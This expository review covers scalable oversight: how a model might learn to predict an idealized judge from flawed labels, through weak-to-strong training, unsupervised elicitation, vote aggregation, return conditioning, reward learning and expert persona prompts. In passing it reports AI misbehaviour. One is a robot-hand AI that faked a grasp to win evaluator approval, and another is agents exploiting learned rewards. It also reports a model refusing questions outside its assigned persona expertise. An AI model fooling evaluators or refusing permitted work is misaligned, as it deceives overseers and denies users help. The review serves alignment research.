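Even unlimited labels would not show that the engineer is making a mistake about 29 February. She may know about these faults and think a program that fails on one day in 1,461 is good enough, in which case an idealized version of her would pass it too.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her behaviour reveals only the combination *p*(*R*). Someone who wants *R* and pursues it sensibly acts exactly like someone who wants the opposite, −*R*, and always works against her own wishes. In any reasonable programming language the two descriptions are about equally long, so a preference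 for simple explanations can't rule out the absurd one. Other degenerate explanations, such as that she wants nothing and just happens to act this way, are simpler than the sensible one.

Developers therefore need an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and they can't derive it from the engineer's behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and they often agree. To judge whether a program meets its written specification, a developer can also set the clock to 29 February and run it. But to judge whether the program is good enough to release, the developer has to decide which of the engineer's habits an idealized engineer would keep.

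### Students that outdo their supervisors

So far, the argument suggests that a capable model trained on flawed labels will copy the flaws. In experiments, models have copied only some of them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human labeler. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its best possible accuracy. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

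(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

A perfect copy of the supervisor would score 0. On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. The second result is more worrying because RLHF depends on such predictions.

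The students did copy some errors. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a student that is always right will agree with it on 70%. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than an always-right student would. Some improved early in training, then got worse before they had seen all the data once, as they began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the share recovered on the language tasks, but choosing that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

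Larger students, however, copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. The researchers also tried a training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

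One explanation is that the supervisors' errors were hard for the students to predict. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its judgments exactly, the student hardly improved on it. When the supervisor was equally accurate but its errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that was easy to copy, and the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, as if it had learned to predict the rested engineer, without the Friday mistakes but with those about 29 February.

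They also made copying trivial by including the supervisor's answer in each question. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence objective, students recovered about 5%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

This matters because a language model has far more practice at predicting people than at predicting the errors of a small language model. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human labelers very easily, so their own results may be too optimistic. Their experiments also can't show that the students moved towards an idealized overseer in particular, because they scored students against correct answers, which a direct translator would also give.

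### Later attempts to filter out errors

Theorists have since tried to explain when a student avoids learning its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts their explanations into three groups: the student has more capacity than its teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it absorbs the errors. The gains can be large in favourable conditions. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyse a simple kind of two-layer network in which the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so that halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to a quarter.

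Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why we shouldn't count on such gains. They study student models that learn linearly from their labels. In their main case, a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. A large model trained on human writing can probably represent many human errors.

A developer also can't tell from unlabeled data which case she is in. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the same supervisor trains the same student on the same inputs in two possible worlds that differ only in the correct answers. Training makes things worse in one world, where the student's average squared error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, and better in the other, where the errors are 8.25 and 11.25. Without correct labels, the developer would observe the same things in both worlds. A few correct labels can be enough to distinguish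 them, and the number she needs depends on how much the unlabeled data leaves undetermined, not on the size of the student.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also looked for better training methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They spent seven days tuning earlier methods on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. After five days, the agents had a method that recovered 97%. The same method recovered 94% on maths and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

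Another of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, explicitly separates the labeler's tendencies from the truth. It treats each label as a possibly corrupted copy of the true answer, with error rates that depend on features of the example, such as the labeler's confidence. It estimates those rates, combines them with the larger model's own assessment of each answer, and trains the student on the result. Then it re-estimates the rates using the student's predictions and repeats. This can remove predictable mistakes as well as random ones, but it relies on the larger model's assessment rather than working out what the labeler would have thought with more time.

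Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, within the noise. They suspect they did a poor job of eliciting the model's opinions, since they asked only for an immediate choice between A and B. A more basic limitation is that the agents could score their methods against correct answers as often as they liked. Developers who need this technique because nobody can judge the answers would not have those scores.

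### Training on easy labels or none

Developers could also avoid teaching a model the labeler's mistakes by leaving out the labels that contain them. Easy-to-hard methods train the model on simple questions with reliable labels, in the hope that it will apply the same standard to harder ones. Unsupervised elicitation searches without labels for answers that are consistent with one another, or for patterns in the model's internal activity that might correspond to truth.

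In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic to test both approaches. They used versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Some methods used prompts, while others trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. For example, the researchers trained the easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder tasks.

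In one test, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem, along with a remark that a professor had given one of the answers, chosen at random. With this remark, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Adding punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. These methods still tended to defer to someone, even though they had no labeler's mistakes to copy. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except one type of ensemble (a combination of many probes) gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

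The researchers also tested how well each method distinguished safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. A method's score was how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the unlabeled training examples were safe, as they might be in practice, only the easy-to-hard probe on the larger model scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87. That probe does not use the unlabeled examples, so their imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.67 on the smaller model.

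A further test mixed maths solutions with political opinions on questions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the opinions middling scores. None of the methods did this, and many were about as confident about the politics as about the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that one prompting method marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Such a method would poorly represent an idealized judge who thought that a question had no single right answer.

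Combining unsupervised and easy-to-hard training, or pooling many probes, helped only sometimes. The study did not test weak-to-strong methods or methods that retrain the whole model, and these might do better. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their data is artificial, particularly the mixture of maths and politics.

The researchers could detect these failures because they had the correct answers. A developer who used the same methods on questions beyond human ability might never find out that her model had learned to agree with professors. To check, she would need cases where a professor is wrong and a better procedure has established the right answer.

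## Predicting a better judge than any in the data

Even if a developer can specify a judge better than anyone who supplied labels, the model still has to predict that judge's verdicts. Its training data will usually mix the verdicts of good and bad judges. If the judges make different mistakes, the model can cancel them out, which is denoising. If they know about different subjects, it can rely on the expert in each, which is selection. Neither requires extrapolation, which is reaching a verdict that nobody in the data would have reached. The proposal needs extrapolation whenever the idealized judge would overrule everyone.

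### What a vote can and can't fix

Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time, although no member does better than 70%. With 101 such judges, it would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

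Now suppose that one question in ten misleads every judge. Each judge is independently right on about 78% of the other questions, and so is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority of five is right 83.1% of the time, almost the same as before. But the majority of 101 is right only 90% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise that figure.

A simple vote also gives a bad judge as much weight as a good one. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how good each judge is without knowing any of the right answers. It assumes that each question has a hidden true answer, that each judge has fixed error rates, and that the judges err independently. One can start with the majority's answers, count how often each judge agrees with them, give more weight to those who agree more often, work out the answers again, and repeat until the answers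 and weights stop changing. On yes-or-no questions, a judge with accuracy *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That is about 2.2 for a judge who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60%, so one 90% judge can narrowly outvote five 60% judges.

The "true answer" in this method is whatever best explains the pattern of agreement, which may be a shared mistake. Suppose five engineers label 1,000 programs, 50 of which fail only on 29 February. Four of the engineers never check for this, so they label those 50 as working but get the rest right. The fifth checks and labels all 1,000 correctly. The method will label the 50 programs as working and score the four engineers at 100% and the fifth at 95%. A developer who then asked for the most competent judge would get one of the four.

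We can't tell from the labels alone whether the hidden answers are all reversed. If we reverse every answer and change each judge's accuracy from *p* to 1 − *p*, the labels are equally probable. So we also have to assume that most judges do better than chance.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested denoising on chess. They trained small language models on human games from the website Lichess to continue the written record of a game, one character at a time. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and two others on games between players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. For scale, the usual formula predicts that a player rated 500 points above her opponent will score about 95% of the available points. The researchers did not give the models the ratings, the rules or a view of the board.

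A language model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature 1, a model trained on chess games chooses each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near temperature 0, it almost always chooses the most probable move. If 40% of players would capture a queen and the others would each blunder differently, the model at low temperature almost always captures the queen.

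Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary for a model to beat its best teacher in a simple setting where every teacher is equally likely to have supplied any given example. At temperature 1, a perfectly trained model's score is the average of its teachers' scores. At low temperature, its output is in effect the result of a vote among them.

The experiments supported this. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They found less variety in the 1500 group's moves, although they could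 measure it only in common positions, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Compared with temperature 1, the lowest temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. A player who stopped making occasional blunders would be expected to improve in the same way. The researchers say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. An overseer produced this way would be like the engineer without her Friday mistakes.

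### Choosing and combining experts

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model may still learn whom to believe. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created a fictional world of people, places and facts, along with simulated experts who each knew part of it. The researchers then trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their errors were scattered over many answers, so about 20 votes were usually enough for the right answer to win.

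In another experiment, the experts specialised, and each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the models became almost perfectly accurate. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces the mixture of their answers can beat both only if:

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0

Here *r* is how well an expert answers a question, *g* is the probability that she answered it in the data, and E is the average over all questions. In other words, each expert has to answer more of the questions she is better at.

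For example, suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 70% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the answers in her own field, the model will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. But if an employer assigns the questions at random, *g*ₐ = *g*_b and the model is right only 70% of the time. Raters who have to judge whatever comes next are in this position. So a developer who wants selection to work should send questions to specialists, or at least record who answered what.

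The hardest experiment tested a model on facts that no expert knew. One expert might know which town a person was born in, while another knew which country the town was in, so neither could name the person's country of birth. The researchers trained the model on single facts from all the experts and on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know. It answered 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that used simple associations between words. When the model wrote down the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%.

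This result comes closest to what an idealized overseer would do. An investigator who spends a month on the SmartVault might mostly combine facts that different people already know. But Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate step reduces the problem to selection, since some expert knows each part. Their framework does not cover what they call "skill discovery", and the experiment does not test whether a model can predict a judge who would need an idea that nobody in the data had.

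### Turning up the skill inside a model

If a model represents how good a judge is, perhaps developers can increase that value. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tried this with chess skill, using models trained on 16 million Lichess games. A probe of the larger model's internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The model had evidently learned to estimate skill because doing so helped it predict the next move.

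Karvonen then averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players, and added the difference to the model's activity while it played. The opponent was the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. These are the larger model's win rates:

| Start of the game | Unmodified | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
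| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Adding skill helped the model greatly after random moves but only slightly from a normal start. A game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model probably went on to predict terrible moves, and the added skill restored some of its ability. There was less to restore in games with a normal start. Karvonen notes that the average player in the data was rated 1690, already above the model's own level. Adding too much skill produced illegal moves and random characters.

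A developer could use this method on a model that gives poor answers because it has inferred a poor judge. Prompts that describe an expert speaker are meant to have a similar effect. But Karvonen's experiment gives no evidence that moving further in the same direction produces a better player than those the model could already imitate.

### Asking for a better performance than any on record

Reinforcement-learning researchers have tested extrapolation more directly. In the method popularised by *Decision Transformer* (2021), developers take records of past play and label each moment with the total reward the player went on to earn, called the return. They train a model to predict the player's next action from the situation and the return. They then enter the return they want, which can be higher than any in the records, such as 1,000 when the best recorded score is 600.

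Asking a model for a higher score than any in its data sometimes works. *Decision Transformer* reports that its model could respond to such requests on Atari games like Seaquest. But Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that these requests can also make performance much worse. They tested a simpler network on a simulated walking robot. When most of the recorded runs were poor, the network's performance rose with the requested return up to about the best recorded return, then dropped sharply.

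The Decision Transformer's performance held steady in the same test, apparently because the model could ignore requests unlike those in its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues changed its design so that it could not ignore them, its performance dropped too. Their remedy trains a model to respond to extreme requests by acting much as it would in the best recorded runs, which makes it more reliable by discouraging extrapolation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the training objective does not constrain what a model does when asked for a return far above those in the data.

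Sometimes the data contains the parts of a better performance, but the model does not combine them. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) proves this with a two-step game. In the recorded plays, both first moves led to a return of 1, although a player could go on to earn 2 after one of them. When someone asks for 2, the model can only use the plays that earned 1, which include both first moves equally often.

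Luck causes a different problem, described in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). Suppose cautious investors always earn 5%, while reckless ones double their money one time in 20 and otherwise lose it all. Every investor who doubled her money was reckless, so a model asked to double its money will imitate the reckless ones. Similarly, a developer who asked for a judge with a perfect record might get one who had guessed boldly and been lucky. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the outcome the developer asks for and the average result she cares about. When the two match, imitating successes is a cautious way to improve on the data, and its main fault is that it may improve too little.

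### Learning what makes one performance better than another

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, had more success with a method called T-REX. It starts from recordings ranked from worst to best. A network gives a reward to each moment, and training adjusts these rewards so that the better of two recordings has the larger total, *R*:

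P(B is better than A) = exp(*R*_B) / (exp(*R*_A) + exp(*R*_B))

A separate agent then plays the game and tries to maximize this learned reward. Because it is not imitating anyone, it may do things that appear in none of the recordings.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers used 12 recordings of an agent that was still learning to play. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. Here are six of the results, each from the best of three training runs:

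| Game | Best recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

On Breakout and Enduro, the learned reward accurately predicted the real score even for play far better than the recordings. On Q*bert, it predicted the real score poorly, and the huge gain came from a trick the agent could repeat, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. On Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, and on Hero it led the agent to score nothing.

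Brown and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to watch pairs of recordings and pick the better one. Depending on the game, their rankings put about 63% to 88% of the pairs in the correct order, and T-REX still beat the best recording in five of the eight games. This is encouraging for the proposal, because people can often tell which of two audits is better even when they couldn't do a better one themselves. As in the weak-to-strong experiments, however, the researchers needed the real scores to tell successes such as Breakout from failures such as Hero.

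### From quick judgments to slow ones

People usually judge better when they have longer to think, so time is a natural scale for comparing judges. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict people's slow judgments from a few slow ones and many quick ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that this resembles an early step in training a model to imitate a person who has help.

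The researchers collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability after 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's statement was true and could search the web, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

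The algorithms had to predict the final answers. In the hardest version, the researchers hid all but about 3% of the final answers in the training data. The table gives the average squared error for some of the methods, so lower is better:

| Prediction | Estimation, all answers | Estimation, 3% | Politics, all answers | Politics, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
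| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| The correct answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The regression was among the best methods, even though it ignored the wording of the question and who was answering. In the politics task, it did only slightly better than always guessing 50%. As the last row shows, a model that always gave the correct answer with full confidence would have predicted people's answers worse than one that always said 50%, because the people were often unsure and sometimes wrong.

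Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Differences in skill between people were hard to tell from noise, and there may have been no differences among the best two-thirds. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for an algorithm to learn from the text which ones people find hard. They recommend tasks in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, more judgments from each person, and richer answers than a single probability. Modern language models would probably make much better use of the questions' wording, but they would not widen the gap between the slow and quick judgments.

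Even a perfect result would have been only modest evidence of extrapolation, because the training data always included some judgments as slow as those in the test. The slowest judgments took eight minutes, whereas a month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or 1,200 times as long.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

If developers know why a judge went wrong, they may not need a scale. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The AI sometimes just put the hand in front of the ball, which looked like a grasp on video, and the evaluators approved. If the developers know that an evaluator believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat her approval as evidence that she likes grasping, and reward the AI for actually grasping the ball.

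The theory describes behaviour by its features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. The evaluator places some value on each feature, and her score and the corrected score use the same values:

- Her score = sum of (how much of each feature she believes is present × its value to her)
- Corrected score = sum of (how much of each feature is actually present × its value to her)

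Suppose an engineer gives program A a score of 3 because she believes it is valid and has no security holes. She gives program B a score of −7 because she believes it is valid but has a hole. So validity must be worth 3 to her and a hole −10. If program A also has a hole, which she missed, its corrected score is 3 − 10 = −7. The corrected score predicts how an engineer with the same values and better information would judge program A, even though the original engineer never gave it that score.

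Without program B, we couldn't tell from her scores how she values security holes. Values of −10 and +10 would both fit, and a model trained on +10 would learn to add holes that she can't see. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, which they define as the set of all changes to the corrected scores that could result from changing the engineer's values without changing any score she gave.

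The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the programs she reviews vary enough to determine how much she values each feature that matters. She doesn't need to understand every program. Her feedback can show how much she minds security holes if she sometimes believes a program has one, even mistakenly. But if no one ever suspects a certain kind of flaw, such as one in the processor, her feedback can't show how much she would mind it.

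The method also requires developers to know what the engineer believed and what the program contained. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable model's internal activity to represent what the program contained. They suggest using the same model, prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of it, to represent her beliefs. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. The prompt might fail because the model could write what a mistaken person would write while its internal activity still represents the truth. The correction also needs an honest report of the facts, as Christiano and colleagues' chain of delegates does.

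### What an extrapolation needs

Suppose reviewers can judge whether a program is faulty with 60% accuracy after one minute, 70% after ten and 80% after 100. If each tenfold increase in time continues to add 10 points, they will reach 90% after 1,000 minutes and 100% after 10,000, which is about a month of work. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the trend has to stop somewhere, but the data from the first 100 minutes don't show where.

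To extrapolate, a developer needs a scale that measures the improvement she wants. The time a judge spends might be one, but a record of success is a poor scale if luck can produce it. The data must also vary along the scale by more than the noise, and in the study of slow judgments it barely did. She also needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. More time should help if patient testing would uncover the remaining faults, but it won't if they are in a processor that nobody will test.

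A trend in accuracy still would not be enough to predict the better judge's verdict on a particular program. If a reviewer would reverse 20% of her 100-minute verdicts after a month, the model has to predict which ones, just as a model of the SmartVault would have to predict what an investigator would find there. The simulated judge can therefore be better than the people in the data only where the model has learned more about programs than they know.

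A developer can partly test for this by holding back her slowest judgments. She could train a model on reviews of up to ten minutes, see how well it predicts the 100-minute reviews, and then pay for a few that last a month. The most useful test cases are programs where the longer review overturned the shorter one, since a model that merely repeated the quick verdict would get them all wrong.

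## What expert and persona prompts show about simulating better judges

The easiest way to ask a model to simulate a better judge is to describe one in the prompt. A developer can begin with "You are a world-class auditor" and leave the model to work out what such a person would write. Researchers have tested this method, called persona conditioning, many times, but mostly on exam questions.

### Inferring who is speaking

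A language model learns to predict documents written by many different people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because persona and situation together predict what she will write. A model that infers who is speaking can therefore predict the next sentence better.

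We can write this as a sum over possible speakers *z*, given the text so far *x*:

P(next words | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(next words | *x*, *z*)

*R²A* (2026) calls the first factor "persona selection" (which speaker the model writes as) and the second "persona realization" (how well the model can write as that speaker).

Suppose that 10% of the people who answer medical questions on a website are doctors, who are right 90% of the time, and that everyone else is right 40% of the time. A model that reproduces this mixture will be right 45% of the time. Suppose the prompt then contains a phrase that half of the doctors use but only 5% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the writer is a doctor rises from 10% to 53%, and the model's accuracy rises to 66%. A prompt that left no doubt that the writer was a doctor would raise it to 90%. No prompt could raise it further unless the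 model could write as someone more accurate than these doctors.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat every prompt as an observation of this kind. A developer who wants a predictor to assume that the diamond is in the vault can only supply text or footage that suggests it, and the predictor continues with whatever would most probably follow. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, as a real document with that title probably would. When they added that the document was a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only a prediction of a document whose author claims to succeed. The prompt "I am a world-class auditor" is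 similarly weak evidence that an expert is writing, since world-class auditors seldom write it.

### A truthful superhuman speaker

In 2022 Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong experiments, proposed a more ambitious use of this inference. His hypothetical prompt lists many questions no human can answer, each followed by its true answer. Burns expects a good enough predictor to answer new questions of the same kind correctly, as far as it can work them out, because the text so far came from a speaker who gets such questions right. To do this, the predictor would have to represent whether an answer is true, not only whether people would believe it.

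Nobody could write that prompt without already having the answers. But Burns also suggests that a prompt might only need to leave a non-negligible chance that the speaker is truthful and superhuman. Suppose a model gives this a probability of 5% and gives the other 95% to the speaker being an ordinary person. If 90% of people would answer yes to a question whose true answer is no, the model's probability for "yes" is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%, so its most probable answer is still wrong. But assigning the other 14.5% correctly depends on what the superhuman speaker would say, which gives the model some reason to work that out internally.

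Burns would look for the result in the model's internal activity instead of its output. His method, a kind of unsupervised elicitation, looks for features that give a statement and its negation opposite values, as truth does. He guesses that a model will have only a few such features, perhaps one for what people would say and one for what is true, and that a little more information would be enough to distinguish them. The plan uses the simulated speaker to build a direct translator, so nobody has to rely on the speaker's verdicts.

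Burns predicted this but had not tested it on superhuman questions. He suspected that the models of the time represented little more than what a human would say is true. The argument also assumes that working out the superhuman speaker's answer improves the model's predictions enough to justify the capacity it uses. If that speaker has a 5% probability, the answer can change the model's prediction by at most five percentage points, and a model of limited size might gain more by predicting ordinary people better.

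Later work shows that a model's internal representation of truth can depend on the role it is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They measured how well it did so with a margin:

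margin = sum over questions of (probe's score for the true answer − its score for the false answer)

A negative margin means the probe ranks the false answers higher. This happened when the researchers told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples. They then retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, to find a representation of truth that the instruction didn't change. Next they replayed conversations in which an AI comes to claim it is conscious or a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but the margin became negative again on questions about the subject of the conversation. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

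Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role that the conversation suggests. If so, a prompt can change what a model represents as true, as Burns's plan requires. But a feature that looks like truth may instead represent what the character the model is playing would assert. A probe trained on an ordinary speaker might also fail on a superhuman one, and the developer would have no answers to check it against.

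### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), an early large study, tested seven models with 162 personas, ranging from dentist to Fidel Castro. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education, which looks like the scale of skill a developer would want to extend. But across broad fields such as the humanities, expert personas did worse than no persona. They did better on narrow subjects, but not reliably. On law questions, the best legal persona ranked first, the prompt without a persona ranked second, and the average legal persona ranked fourth. On health questions, the prompt without a persona ranked first, and the 11 medical personas had an average rank of 58.6.

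Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Personas* that an expert persona should do at least as well as no persona, that irrelevant details should make no difference, and that better-qualified personas should do better. They tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and maths. Expert prompts usually made no significant difference, though they helped in some cases and hurt in others. The best results came from giving Llama 3.1 70B an expert persona suited to each question, such as "an expert in ancient history", which improved performance on 37% of tasks and significantly harmed it on none.

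Qualifications had small effects. Each step up in education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, and each step up in specialization raised it by 0.8. But giving the model a name or a favourite colour could lower its accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure is extreme because the researchers took the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task. Even so, when a developer prompts a model to simulate a slightly wiser judge, an irrelevant detail such as the judge's name could lower accuracy more than extra education raises it.

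In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used harder questions. They tested six models from OpenAI and Google on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, on which people with doctorates in the relevant science score about 65%, and on 300 MMLU-Pro questions about engineering, law and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt. The prompts described a world-class expert in some field, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who believes the moon is made of cheese.

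No expert prompt significantly improved any model's score on GPQA Diamond, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, experts helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the engineering expert added 8.9 points. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain. When its assigned expertise did not match the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The less knowledgeable personas did more harm. All three lowered o4-mini's GPQA score, and the toddler also lowered GPT-4o's. In one odd exception, the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points.

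*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert prompts could also reduce accuracy. On MMLU, a very short expert persona lowered it from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%. In one example, without a persona, the model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one.

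The same prompts helped with tasks that depend on style or on following a policy. A "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%, and expert personas improved scores for writing and for extracting information. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions and recall facts less well. In their tests, however, expert prompts reduced the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.4% to 46.3%, and its social science score to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Worse recall alone would not explain a score below chance, so the model may often have failed to give its answer in the required form.

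The largest models in a more recent study did slightly better as experts. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, tested Qwen3 models of four sizes on MMLU:

| Size of model | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| 8 billion | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| 14 billion | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| 32 billion | 84.1% | 85.6% |

Hu and colleagues may have found losses because they used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters and mostly longer descriptions. Neither team nor the Wharton group tested the strongest models of 2026. If the trend in the table continues, expert prompts might help those models a little more. But the largest gain here is 1.5 points, and even the largest model did worse with an expert prompt in 14 of the 57 subjects.

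### Why it is easier to get a worse judge

A layperson's persona often lowers accuracy, while an expert's rarely raises it. One possible reason is that the model already answers as the best speaker it can manage. Post-training rewards correct and careful answers, so it should make the expert the default. Here is the medical website again, with a second model that post-training has made 98% likely to write as a doctor:

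| Model | Told it is a layperson | No persona | Told it is a doctor |
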